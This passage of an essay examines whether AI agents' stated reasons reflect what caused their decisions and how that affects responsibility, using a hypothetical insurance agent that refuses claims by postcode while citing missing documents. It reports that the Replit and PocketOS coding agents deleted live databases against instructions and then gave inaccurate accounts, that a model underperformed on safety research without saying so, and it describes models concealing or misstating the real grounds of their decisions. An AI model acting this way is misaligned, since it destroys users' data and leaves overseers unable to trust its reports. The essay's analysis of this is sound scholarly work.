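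The effect of a false step depended heavily on how hard the task was for the model. With Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, the false step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of false step made little difference. Changing a number rarely mattered in the school problems but led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic. A second model showed the same pattern, while a third, trained specifically for reasoning, was much less affected by the false steps.

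A model that recovers from a false step may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, so its original reasoning could still have affected the answer. But the experiment suggests that written reasoning explains easy decisions less reliably than hard ones, and most insurance claims are probably easy. It doesn't show that the reasoning given for hard decisions is complete, since a decision can depend on every step the model writes and also on something it leaves out, such as the claimant's postcode.

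### What models can detect about themselves

A model could reliably give faithful reasons if it had some access to its own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models for such access by altering their activations, the internal numbers a model produces as it processes text. He recorded the activations that went with a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern specific to that word. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

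To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the injected word, and then identify the concept. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for having said it. So the model seems to use its earlier states when it judges whether it meant something, but the reason it gives can still be made up.

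In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer a simpler explanation of the injection results: the model may only detect that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate option, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

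The two papers agree that some models can detect an injection. Lindsey concludes from this that current models have some awareness of their internal states, though he calls it highly unreliable. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish such awareness, because a simple check for whether an internal number was too high would also detect injections. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Lindsey's models because outsiders can't alter them.

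A general sense that something is wrong would not explain how Claude often named the right concept. The evidence from other models is mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that one model could partly identify the concept. That model detected only 0.3% of injections at first, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, with almost no increase in false alarms.

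*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how a model detects an injected concept. The concept activates one group of features, which suppress another group that would otherwise make the model answer "no". That counts against the idea that injections just make models more inclined to say yes, though it doesn't rule out that the model is reacting to anything unusual.

None of these experiments tests whether a model knows why it made an ordinary decision. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained one model to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same data. The second model predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. But Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own decisions were more useful than explanations by other models that had made the same decision. It is still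 unclear whether a model has any advantage over a well-informed observer in explaining its decisions.

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into English and are trained to produce descriptions from which a second network can rebuild them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can allow this reconstruction and still be wrong about what the activations do. When Karvonen and colleagues gave such descriptions to an observer, the observer's predictions of the model's behaviour didn't improve.

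### How well people explain themselves

People's explanations of their own choices are not fully reliable either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked. The model that always picked the first show on its list made much the same mistake.

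Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about why people act, since observers who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations. In one of their studies, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason. Critics such as Ben Newell and David Shanks reply that position may not have been the immediate cause. They suggest that shoppers worked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. If so, a shopper who said that the last pair seemed at least as good as the others was reporting part of the real process. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards, which may be some reason to prefer a model's chain of thought to its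 later account.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice with details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" closely resembles this one, because both produced justifications for choices that had not been made.

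But people who miss a swap may have known why they made the original choice and then forgotten a face they saw for a few seconds and cared little about. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues later interviewed people carefully about how they had chosen before showing them the swapped photograph. Those people detected 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third without the interview.

These experiments, like the planted-hint test, are designed to draw out wrong explanations, so they don't measure how often people or models explain themselves wrongly in daily life. But they show that a clerk's sincere explanation needs checking too.

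### Confabulation, omission and deception

A stated reason can mislead in several ways, and the differences matter for blame. Confabulation is giving a plausible but false reason without intending to deceive. Omission is leaving out something that affected the decision, even if everything stated is true. Deception is trying to make someone believe something false.

If the document that the insurance agent said was missing was in the file, and the agent just produced a typical reason for refusing a claim, it confabulated. If a document really was missing, but the agent would have overlooked this at another address, it omitted the postcode's role in the decision. If it gave a false reason to keep the claimant from discovering the postcode rule, it deceived them. On Keshet's view that nothing means anything to a language model, the agent could not have intended to deceive, but an investigator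 could still ask whether the system produces false reasons because they mislead people.

The planted-hint test can't distinguish a model that conceals a hint from one that merely omits it. Young describes models as suppressing in their answers what they had acknowledged in their chains of thought. "Suppressing" suggests concealment, but the models may have left out the hint simply because the instructions only required them to select an answer. It would be better evidence of deception if a model wrote about the hint in its chain of thought and then denied using it when asked.

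Models can also misreport their source material and their own work. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise documents containing claims that the models treat as false or harmful. One version of Tulu 3 stated the opposite of the source, without warning, in 6.2% of summaries on safety topics. After further training on which answers people prefer, it did so in 46.9%. The researchers think this training penalised the model for repeating harmful claims, which would explain the false summaries without assuming that the model planned to mislead readers. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

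A false letter alone would not show that the claims agent was deceiving people. Submitting the same claim from two addresses could reveal that the postcode affected the decision, but not why the letter gave a document as the reason. Better evidence would be a chain of thought in which the agent mentions the postcode and considers how to hide it, or a pattern in which the agent gives claimants the false reason but gives the true one to the engineers who maintain it.

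## What unreliable reasons do to responsibility

A false reason can mislead people other than the claimant. The clerk, the insurer's managers, the developer's engineers and perhaps a judge will all read the agent's explanation, and each will use it to make a different decision.

### How people use a stated reason

Because the agent cited a missing document, the clerk can excuse letting the refusal stand by saying that it looked normal. If the agent had cited the claimant's postcode, the clerk would have known that the refusal was unfair. The insurer benefits even more from the stated reason. Policies usually require claimants to prove their losses, so a missing document might justify the refusal and make it look like the claimant's fault.

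Investigators use reasons as evidence of what somebody intended. If the agent had replied that it was instructed to be strict with that district, investigators would look for the manager who wrote the instructions. A missing document gives them no reason to look for anyone. An unreliable agent could also claim to be following an instruction that no manager gave, which would lead investigators to suspect an innocent person.

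Engineers choose a repair based on the stated reason, so the false reason can lead them to work on the upload page when they should be removing addresses from the claims.

The reason is supposed to tell the claimant why the agent refused the claim. A claimant who knew that the postcode was behind the refusal could object that the policy covers every address. A claimant given the false reason looks for a document that the insurer already has, and when they send it again, the agent may find another reason to refuse.

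None of this changes who deserves blame, but the false reason makes an engineer who hid the postcode pattern harder to find. That matters to anyone who wants wrongdoers to get what they deserve.

### Defending a decision is not reporting its cause

Unreliable stated reasons most weaken views that tie responsibility to answerability, because those views make giving one's reasons central to being responsible. A forum post, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, points out that until recently anything that could explain its actions could also be held to account for them. Language models can produce such explanations, so an explanation alone no longer shows that there is someone to hold to account.

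One might hope to test a model by arguing with it. In September 2026, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, did this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly right answer. Their method has four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict on a dilemma. The researchers keep both the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it gave afterwards.
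2. Another model works out what type of argument each text contains and writes the critical questions that suit that type. An argument from a rule, for example, invites the question of whether this case is an exception.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, also language models, score whether the answers are believable, relevant and sufficient. People settle the cases where the judges disagree about whether a defence failed.

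Most of the models' scored defences met every criterion, but about 18% failed at least one. Two of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two thirds of those failures. Hedging that left too little of the original claim was more common than self-contradiction, which was rare.

These scores measure how well a model can defend a verdict, not whether the defence reports what caused the verdict. A barrister can defend a client's conduct with excellent reasons that never occurred to the client. Suppose the insurance agent were questioned in the same way about its refusal. It could reply that the policy requires a receipt, that the rule applies to everyone and that nothing makes this claim an exception. If the receipt is in the file, someone who opens the file can see that the defence is false. But if the receipt is missing, and the agent would have overlooked this at another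 address, every answer is true and the defence is very good, even though the agent refused the claim because of the postcode.

Henselmans and colleagues found some evidence that models present their decisions differently from how they reach them. The justification used a different type of argument from the earlier reasoning in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the arguments in the reasoning and 16% in the justifications. This doesn't prove that the justifications were false, since a decision can rest on several considerations and a model may mention whichever is easiest to explain. The reasoning also held up slightly better under questioning than the justification, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap may partly reflect the set-up, because a model defending its reasoning was given both texts, while a model defending its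 justification was given only the justification.

Another drawback of using the scoring on real complaints is that it penalises a model for weakening its position under questioning. An insurer answering a wronged claimant often should weaken its position, and the researchers say their dilemmas include no affected person who could accept or reject a concession.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, noticed a related problem in a conversation with Claude Sonnet. The model argued against banning AI companions, partly because they comfort lonely people. Muhammad then told it to assume that long-term studies showed the companions made users more withdrawn and less healthy. It agreed that this would weaken its position but never withdrew the claim about comfort. One conversation is weak evidence, and some people are just as evasive. But a claimant would recognise this behaviour from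 dealing with someone who admits that a document might be in the file and still won't withdraw the refusal.

### Who can change the reason

In *Follow the Norm* (August 2026), Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues examined where a model's reasons come from. They trained one version of each of three small, publicly downloadable models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from a dataset based largely on online forums. They trained another version on the same rules reversed. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas in which an assistant had to reveal or conceal something, such as a partner's secret or a job that went to an unqualified favourite. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the stated reasons by type, without knowing which version had produced them.

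Before training on the inverted rules, one model, LLaMA, gave rules and professional limits as its reasons in 40% of the sample and moral principles in another 40%. After that training, it gave self-interested reasons in 85%, often about protecting someone's reputation. The deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt) had just as much effect. When they told the model to be honest and fair, even the version trained on the inverted rules gave moral principles every time. When they encouraged the opposite, the untrained version gave self-interested reasons in 85% of the sample. Each percentage comes from only 20 responses, but the effects in LLaMA are too large to be just luck. Another model, Qwen, still gave mostly moral reasons after training on the inverted rules.

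This study measures what changes the reasons a model states, but not whether those reasons drove the model's choices. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because holding someone to account means judging the explanation they offer, not their hidden mental processes, so investigators can treat a system's reasons as testimony. Their standard is too lenient even for people. If an employer says it rejected an applicant for lack of experience but hired others with less, a court can conclude that the stated reason was a pretext.

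The results are more useful as evidence about the companies. If a few lines of instructions can change a model's reasons from self-interest to honesty, an insurer can influence what its agent tells claimants, for example by instructing it always to give a reason based on paperwork. The agent's reason would then be partly the insurer's own words, which is a good argument for holding the insurer responsible for them.

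### The testimony gap

Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's choices, has since extended the worry to what machines tell people. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday, your friend can ask how you know and complain if it is shut. Sparrow and Flenady think that machines can't be responsible for anything, and conclude that machines can't assert anything either.

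Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is usually right, you can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, much as you could from a light sensor. But you can't ask the parrot to defend its claim. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs have the same status until a person vouches for them, and that person then has to defend them. A clerk who tells the claimant that the system found no document has given an excuse for repeating the refusal, but hasn't justified it.

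The defect Sparrow and Flenady describe, that nobody stands behind an agent's words, is separate from unreliability. A perfectly accurate agent could still have it, and a careless clerk who is often wrong doesn't. The insurance agent has both defects. If it were reliable, the insurer could vouch for it based on its record, which Sparrow and Flenady allow even when nobody fully understands how a machine works. But a good record of deciding claims doesn't show that the agent explains its decisions accurately. An agent might make the right decision 99% of the time and still give a false reason for most of the decisions it gets wrong.

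They also warn against making someone vouch for a machine without any way to check it. A clerk who has to sign every letter but can't see what drove the decisions is in this position.

An argument mentioned earlier holds that the clerk is responsible for a decision based on the agent's recommendation only if an explanation of the recommendation is available. Its defenders want the explanation to name what actually caused the recommendation, so that the clerk can work out why they disagree with the agent. If the agent had cited the postcode, the clerk could have objected that an address is no reason to refuse a valid claim. Because it cited a missing document instead, the clerk seems to need only to check the file. If the document is missing, the clerk will agree with the agent without ever considering the postcode.

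### When excuses cost nothing

Unreliable reasons are less of a problem for people who see blame as a convention. The claimant can still complain, the agent can explain or apologise, and everyone can treat the matter as closed. This exchange can work even if the explanation is false, as long as people accept it.

Excuses only work in the practice of assigning responsibility if people can't always produce one. A clerk who invents a missing document risks getting caught and losing a job. An agent faces no such risk and can write a plausible excuse for every refusal. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 claims, 80 of them rightly, because a document is missing. If staff wrote the letters, they might invent a missing document in 4 of the 20 wrongful cases and give a weak reason in the other 16. A claimant who received a letter about a missing document could then be about 95% confident that it was true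 (80 out of 84). If an agent gives that reason in all 20 wrongful cases, the figure falls to 80%. This is the same as the share of refusals that were right, so the claimant learns nothing from the excuse about whether the refusal was right. Claimants who realise this will also stop believing the letters that are true.

Apologies have a similar problem. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that statements, promises and apologies create obligations to a particular listener. If a chatbot gives you false information, somebody owes *you* a correction, but the chatbot seems unfit to owe anything. Löhr doubts that treating its owner as the real speaker solves this, and prefers to broaden the idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot. That seems unnecessary in the insurance case, since the letter has the insurer's name on it and the tribunal in the Air Canada case readily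 held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database. Analytics India Magazine reports that it did so despite a file telling it to make no more changes without permission. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as afterwards calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and telling Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work. Tom's Hardware reports that it also said it had "panicked".

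In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him a rollback couldn't restore the data because every version of the database was gone, but that the rollback then worked. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible.

The confession was correct about the most important fact, that the agent had deleted the data, but wrong that the loss was permanent. A user who believed the loss was permanent might have given up on the data and demanded far too much compensation. Analytics India Magazine repeated the false claim as fact, and added that the AI's own logs confirmed it.

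The agent's statement about panicking is harder to assess. It sounds like a reason for what it did, and a person who panicked might deserve some sympathy. But nobody outside the company could tell whether anything like panic had happened, or whether the agent had just produced what people tend to say after a disaster.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded without relying on the agent's explanation. In a post that NDTV quotes, he called the deletion unacceptable, promised Lemkin a refund and announced an investigation. The company also began separating development databases from those that hold live data, a fix that works regardless of why the agent deleted the data.

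A fuller confession can also mislead. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. When its founder, Jer Crane, asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* also reports that Crane thought the deletion was possible because a password-like token created for managing web addresses could also delete the database, and because the cloud provider's system asked for no confirmation. The passages of the confession that Raj quotes mention neither problem, so someone who accepted them as the whole story would put all the blame on the agent. Crane didn't, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes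 him as blaming an entire industry for connecting agents to live systems before making them safe.

### Repairing the wrong cause

On a forward-looking view, it matters a great deal whether the agent's words are true, regardless of whether they count as testimony. Suppose the postcode pattern causes 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, but the letters mention documents, so the insurer spends 50,000 dollars on a better upload page. It will still have about 1,000 wrongful refusals next year.

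Some repairs, like Replit's, don't depend on knowing the cause. The insurer could let the agent approve claims but require a person to decide, from the original file, any claim the agent would refuse. This would catch refusals based on postcodes as well as those with causes nobody has thought of. But it is expensive, and it only works if the person doesn't see the agent's reason first, because a false reason may persuade them.

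A developer could also make matters worse by training the agent on its stated reasons. If the developer penalises every letter that mentions a postcode, the agent may learn to leave the postcode out of its letters while still using the postcode to decide.

### The reply that people confabulate too

The experiments on choice blindness showed that people also give false reasons in good faith, and others still hold them responsible. Muhammad considers the objection that few human conversations would meet a strict standard for giving reasons, and concedes that the standard is demanding. So it may seem unfair to dismiss a machine's reasons as unreliable when people's reasons can be unreliable too.

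The reply is right that an agent can be responsible without accurate self-knowledge. A manager who rejects an applicant out of prejudice, while sincerely believing the decision was about experience, has still treated the applicant unfairly. But the example also weakens the case for relying on the agent's word, because it shows that people assign responsibility using other evidence, such as how the manager treated similar applicants. The same kind of evidence is available about the insurer.

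People can also act on their explanations and be held to them, which may not be true of the agent. A clerk who blames a missing document can search for it, admit the mistake and remember it next time. If the clerk lied, the employer can impose a penalty that the clerk will care about. The clerk's explanation is therefore worth hearing even when it is a poor guide to what happened. An agent with no memory of the conversation offers the claimant none of these benefits, though one that keeps records and can reopen claims would offer some.

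If one agent handles every claim and every appeal, a claimant who appeals may get the same false reason twice. With 200 clerks, the appeal would probably reach someone with different blind spots from the first clerk's.

In one respect, the agent is easier to check than a person. The insurer can give it the same claim with a different address as often as it likes, but an investigator can't do this with a clerk, who would remember the claim.

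### What to use instead of the system's word

Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 claims in a month and gives a missing document as the reason every time. Suppose also that each check works perfectly. The numbers below are invented.

| What really happened | Refusals | Found by reading the letters | Found by opening the files | Found by changing the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document missing, refused at any address | 800 | – | – | – |
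| Document missing, but overlooked at other addresses | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Document in the file | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The postcode affected 200 decisions. Reading the letters reveals none of them, and opening the files reveals 80. Resubmitting each claim with a different address, a *counterfactual test*, reveals all 200.

Real tests are harder to interpret because language models' outputs are partly random. If an agent refuses a borderline claim half the time at any address, submitting it once from each of two addresses will produce different decisions half the time by chance, so the insurer has to repeat the test. If the agent refuses the claim in 18 of 20 attempts from one address and 3 of 20 from another, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Someone also has to think of testing addresses. And the test shows only that the address affected the decision, not whether a manager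 asked for this or the agent learned it from old claims.

Logs can help to answer that. They should record the claim as the agent received it, the version of the model, the deployer's instructions, any reasoning the model wrote and every action it took. *Follow the Norm* shows that changing the instructions can change the reasons, which is a strong argument for logging them. Other software should write the log, because an agent's own record of its conduct could be as unreliable as its stated reasons. The model's reasoning isn't always accessible. OpenAI encrypted the reasoning of GPT-5.4, so Henselmans and colleagues could score only the justifications it gave afterwards. An insurer using such a model would have to persuade the developer to share the reasoning.

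A person or a company has to answer the claimant, because logs and tests cannot. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a research leader whose AI secretary handles her mail. The secretary declines meetings one by one, each for a sensible reason, until a student has lost most of her supervision. The paper argues that the student is entitled to an answer from the research leader even if nobody can work out what the agent weighed. Like the unlucky lorry driver described earlier, the research leader has to answer even if she did nothing wrong, because she set the terms on which the agent acted and had a chance to take precautions.

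Baum and colleagues apply this only to individuals who delegate work to an agent, but it fits the insurer well. The insurer could give the claimant a good answer without relying on the agent's stated reasons: "We don't know why our agent cited a missing document. Your document was in the file, and the same claim succeeds from other addresses. The refusal was wrong, and we are paying you today."

Under their proposal, the person in charge reviews the logs and the agent's justifications after each period of work, then improves the agent's instructions. But if the justifications are false, a conscientious reviewer may find nothing to improve. The secretary's reasons for declining each meeting looked fine, and only the pattern across many meetings revealed the problem. Reviewers would do better to look for such patterns before reading the justifications.

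### Does a known weakness excuse the insurer?

Any insurer can now find out that language models often misreport their reasons. It could argue that this unreliability excuses it, because no developer sells a model whose explanations are always faithful, and it is unfair to blame a company for not knowing something nobody could have told it. The insurer may have picked the best agent available and warned customers about its limits. Perhaps the agent also makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced, who also gave unreliable reasons. Claimants as a group might then be worse off if the insurer stopped using it.

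The case against the insurer is that it chose to rely on explanations it knew might be false. A driver who knows that the fuel gauge sticks can't blame the gauge for running out of petrol. The insurer could easily have checked the explanations with a counterfactual test. It also went further than the driver by sending the claimant, under its own name, a reason it had no good grounds to believe. That would have been wrong even if the refusal had been correct.

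Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that if nobody can properly oversee a high-risk agent with current technology, companies should wait rather than lower the standard. This is persuasive where a mistake could kill someone, but less so for small insurance claims, where a company can correct most mistakes with money if it finds them.

The excuse works better for individuals than for the company. A clerk who had no way to run tests, and whose employer presented the agent's reasons as reliable, is not to blame for believing them. The insurer can use the excuse only if reasonable testing would have missed the cause of the refusal. The use of postcodes doesn't qualify, because everyone in the industry knows that an address can stand in for race or income. If the agent had refused claims because of the font in an attached receipt, and the insurer had tested it carefully for other faults, the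 insurer might well be blameless. It would still owe the claimant the money and an explanation.

A printed warning that the reasons may be wrong adds little to the insurer's defence, because the claimant can't act on it. An offer to have someone reread the file without seeing the agent's reason would help much more.

The developer may also be at fault. If it advertised the agent's explanations as accurate, or built the agent so that nobody could inspect its decisions, the insurer has a fair complaint against it. But Baum and colleagues reject the idea that one party's responsibility reduces another's, so the insurer would still be fully answerable to the claimant.

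Incentives also favour the stricter view, up to a point. If unreliable reasons excused the companies that use them, an insurer would benefit from using an agent that nobody could understand. But if companies faced penalties only for false reasons, they could escape punishment by giving no reasons. A rule against false explanations therefore needs to come with a duty to provide an explanation that someone at the company has checked.

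## Whether the assignment holds when the goal changes

Anyone who justifies assigning responsibility by its benefits has to decide which benefits they mean. In the comments on timfduffy, the reader who suspected that people went looking for their reasons for blame also asked Duffy, "instrumentalist for what?" The commenter leans towards instrumentalism too, but worries that any answer will be somewhat arbitrary. An insurer, for example, could answer "for our profits" and defend blaming the clerk because it is cheap. The commenter thinks a strong answer about who is responsible would stay the same under many plausible goals.

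Some philosophers think the goal is less open than that. Vargas, in *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification*, holds that responsibility practices help to make us better people. Vargas's *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility* (2021) adds that people are social creatures who need these practices to secure the benefits of living and working together. This view is a good reply to the insurer that cares only about profits, but it is too general to settle a dispute between an insurer and a developer. People would live together better if the claimant got paid, the agent stopped penalising postcodes and someone apologised, but the best party to pursue for one of these may be the wrong one for another.

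### Scoring the options

*Stability across goals* is the degree to which an assignment of responsibility remains the best one when the goal it is meant to serve changes. One way to measure it is to score each possible assignment on each goal, from 0 if it does nothing for the goal to 1 if it achieves it completely. An assignment's *shortfall* on a goal is the highest score any assignment gets on that goal, minus its own score. An assignment is fully stable if it has no shortfall on any goal, and nearly stable if its largest shortfall is small. In decision theory, "minimax regret" is the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

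The refused insurance claim involves at least four goals. Deterrence gives companies a reason to prevent future wrongful refusals, correction removes the postcode fault from this agent, compensation gets the claimant paid, and recognition acknowledges the victim. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* points out that people who have been harmed often express their feelings to get a response, such as an apology and a change in behaviour. The scores below are invented.

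| Party held responsible | Deterrence | Compensation | Correcting the system | Recognising the victim | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Clerk alone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Developer alone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Insurer, with a right to recover from the developer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The developer scores highest on deterrence and correction because it can repair the agent directly. It scores lower on compensation because it may run out of money, and on recognition because the claimant has never dealt with it. The insurer owes the money and sent the letter, but it has to press the developer to make some repairs. The system gets 0.6 for correction on the assumption that complaints about it reach engineers who can retrain it.

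No option is fully stable when the goal changes, but holding the insurer responsible comes close. The insurer has the best score on two goals and is only 0.1 behind the developer on the other two. The developer is furthest behind the best option on recognition, by 0.4. The clerk is 0.8 behind the best option on both compensation and correction. The system scores 0 on compensation, compared with 0.9 for the insurer.

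Someone who values some goals more than others might prefer a weighted average, but the insurer does well by that method too. If compensation and recognition have equal weight, the developer scores higher than the insurer only when deterrence and correction together make up more than about 78% of the total weight.

A shortfall of 0.1 can matter. If the deterrence score is the proportion of wrongful refusals prevented, and there would otherwise be 1,000 a year, the insurer's shortfall means that 100 more people a year lose $10,000 each. The insurer's result also depends on its right to recover money from the developer. Without that right, the developer would have less reason to test the agent, and the insurer's scores for deterrence and correction might drop to 0.5. Its largest shortfall would then be 0.4, no better than the developer's.

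### Which goals to count

Adding a goal to the table can increase an option's largest shortfall but never reduce it. With enough goals, every option will do badly on something, so the result depends heavily on which goals people include.

Retribution is an obvious goal to add. Suppose the clerk saw the document in the file and let the refusal stand, while both companies had taken every reasonable precaution. Punishing the clerk might score 0.9 for retribution, while the insurer would score 0.1 and the developer and the system 0. If the other scores stay the same, the insurer's largest shortfall rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The clerk's is also 0.8 and the other two options' are 0.9, so no option is close to stable.

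Leibo and colleagues mention a similar-looking goal, satisfying people's psychological need for justice after a harm. This goal is forward-looking because it concerns how people will feel afterwards, and punishing an innocent party might achieve it. If the insurer publicly shut down its agent, some angry customers might feel that justice had been done. A retributivist would disagree, since nobody who deserved to suffer would have suffered. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) suggests that holding AI systems responsible for past harms might serve some of the social goals of responsibility. But it warns that these systems may be unsuitable targets for retributive blame, and that blaming them should not blur the responsibility of their designers and users.

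Using the insurer's profit as a goal changes the result in a different way. Suppose the system scores 1 on this goal, the clerk 0.9, the developer 0.8 and the insurer 0.2. The insurer's largest shortfall is again 0.8, but the developer's is still 0.4, so the developer becomes the most stable choice.

A good reason to leave profit out is that claimants have paid for their cover, and the insurer's wish to keep the money gives them no reason to accept a wrongful refusal. But claimants also want affordable premiums, and premiums might become unaffordable if liability became very expensive. If the system and the clerk score 0.9 on keeping premiums low, the developer 0.7 and the insurer 0.6, the insurer's largest shortfall is 0.3. The insurer is still the most stable option, but by a much smaller margin.

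John Rawls hoped that people with different moral outlooks could support the same political arrangements, each for their own reasons, which he called an "overlapping consensus". An assignment of responsibility that holds under different goals would be a modest example. The agreement would mean less if only the insurer had chosen the goals, so claimants should have a say in which ones are included.

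### The best viable equilibrium

The commenter doubts that any answer would still hold if the goal changed, at least if you imagine yourself all-powerful. But people with realistic amounts of influence might still find a "best viable equilibrium". The two matching outcomes in the game between the public and industry were equilibria. An equilibrium is presumably viable if people could bring it about from where they are now.

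Limited power can make an assignment more stable by removing alternatives. Suppose the insurer knows who built its agent, but refusal letters never name the developer, so claimants can't pursue it. Holding the developer alone responsible is then not viable. Without that option, the insurer scores highest on all four of the original goals, and holding it responsible is fully stable. A claimant who mainly wants money and a regulator who mainly wants fewer errors would both hold the insurer responsible.

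Two rulers with different goals might both settle for making an insurer liable for its automated agent's mistakes if they had only ordinary powers. If they could impose any outcome, they would no longer have to agree. A ruler who wanted every honest claimant paid could order insurers to pay all claims, including fraudulent ones, while one who wanted the cheapest possible insurance could order them to refuse every doubtful claim. Neither policy would last long in an ordinary market, because the first would bankrupt insurers and the second would drive customers away. Rulers with unlimited power would also have less use for responsibility, because they could repair the agent and pay the claimant directly without needing to deter anybody.

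The suggestion is plausible, but it holds only if the goals conflict. Paying the claimant doesn't prevent anyone from correcting the agent or apologising, so an all-powerful ruler could achieve all four of the original goals at once. Limited power also doesn't guarantee a best equilibrium. If one equilibrium suits claimants and another suits companies, the choice between them still depends on whose interests count for more.

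Which options are viable can also depend on who already has power. In the example, the only reason claimants can't pursue the developer is that insurers leave its name out of their letters. A law requiring insurers to include it would make that option viable again and bring back the insurer's shortfall of 0.1. The insurer would then be a less stable choice, but no claimant would be worse off and some would be better off. Stability is therefore useful for choosing among the available options, but it doesn't justify restricting them.

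### Arrangements that last without doing any good

An assignment of responsibility that lasts a long time may not hold when the goal changes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a mathematical model in 1992 in which punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits anyone. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) draws on that result to explain why different societies can settle into very different institutions.

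Punishing people usually leaves the punisher worse off. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that this creates a puzzle, since people who co-operate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. One solution is for people to punish those who fail to punish. They can then enforce behaviour whether or not it is useful.

Suppose an insurer has 100 managers, who by custom reprimand a clerk after every bad refusal, even when the software was at fault. Each manager loses 10 a month in lost staff because of the custom, and nobody benefits. A manager who defends a clerk loses 15 through colleagues' disapproval, and so does any colleague who doesn't join in the disapproval. A colleague who joins in loses only 1, so the others have reason to disapprove of anyone who breaks the custom. No manager can therefore gain by stopping alone, although together they lose 1,000 a month by continuing.

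People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had groups of four play a game in which each player could keep money or put it into a shared pot. In the harmful version, every dollar in the pot shrank to 80 cents, which the four players shared equally. A player who put in 10 dollars got 2 back and gave the others 2 each, so the group lost 2 dollars. Players put in 0.7 units per round on average when they couldn't punish each other, and 3.4 when they could. Those who could punish ended the experiment with 10.8 units less on average than those who couldn't. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it.

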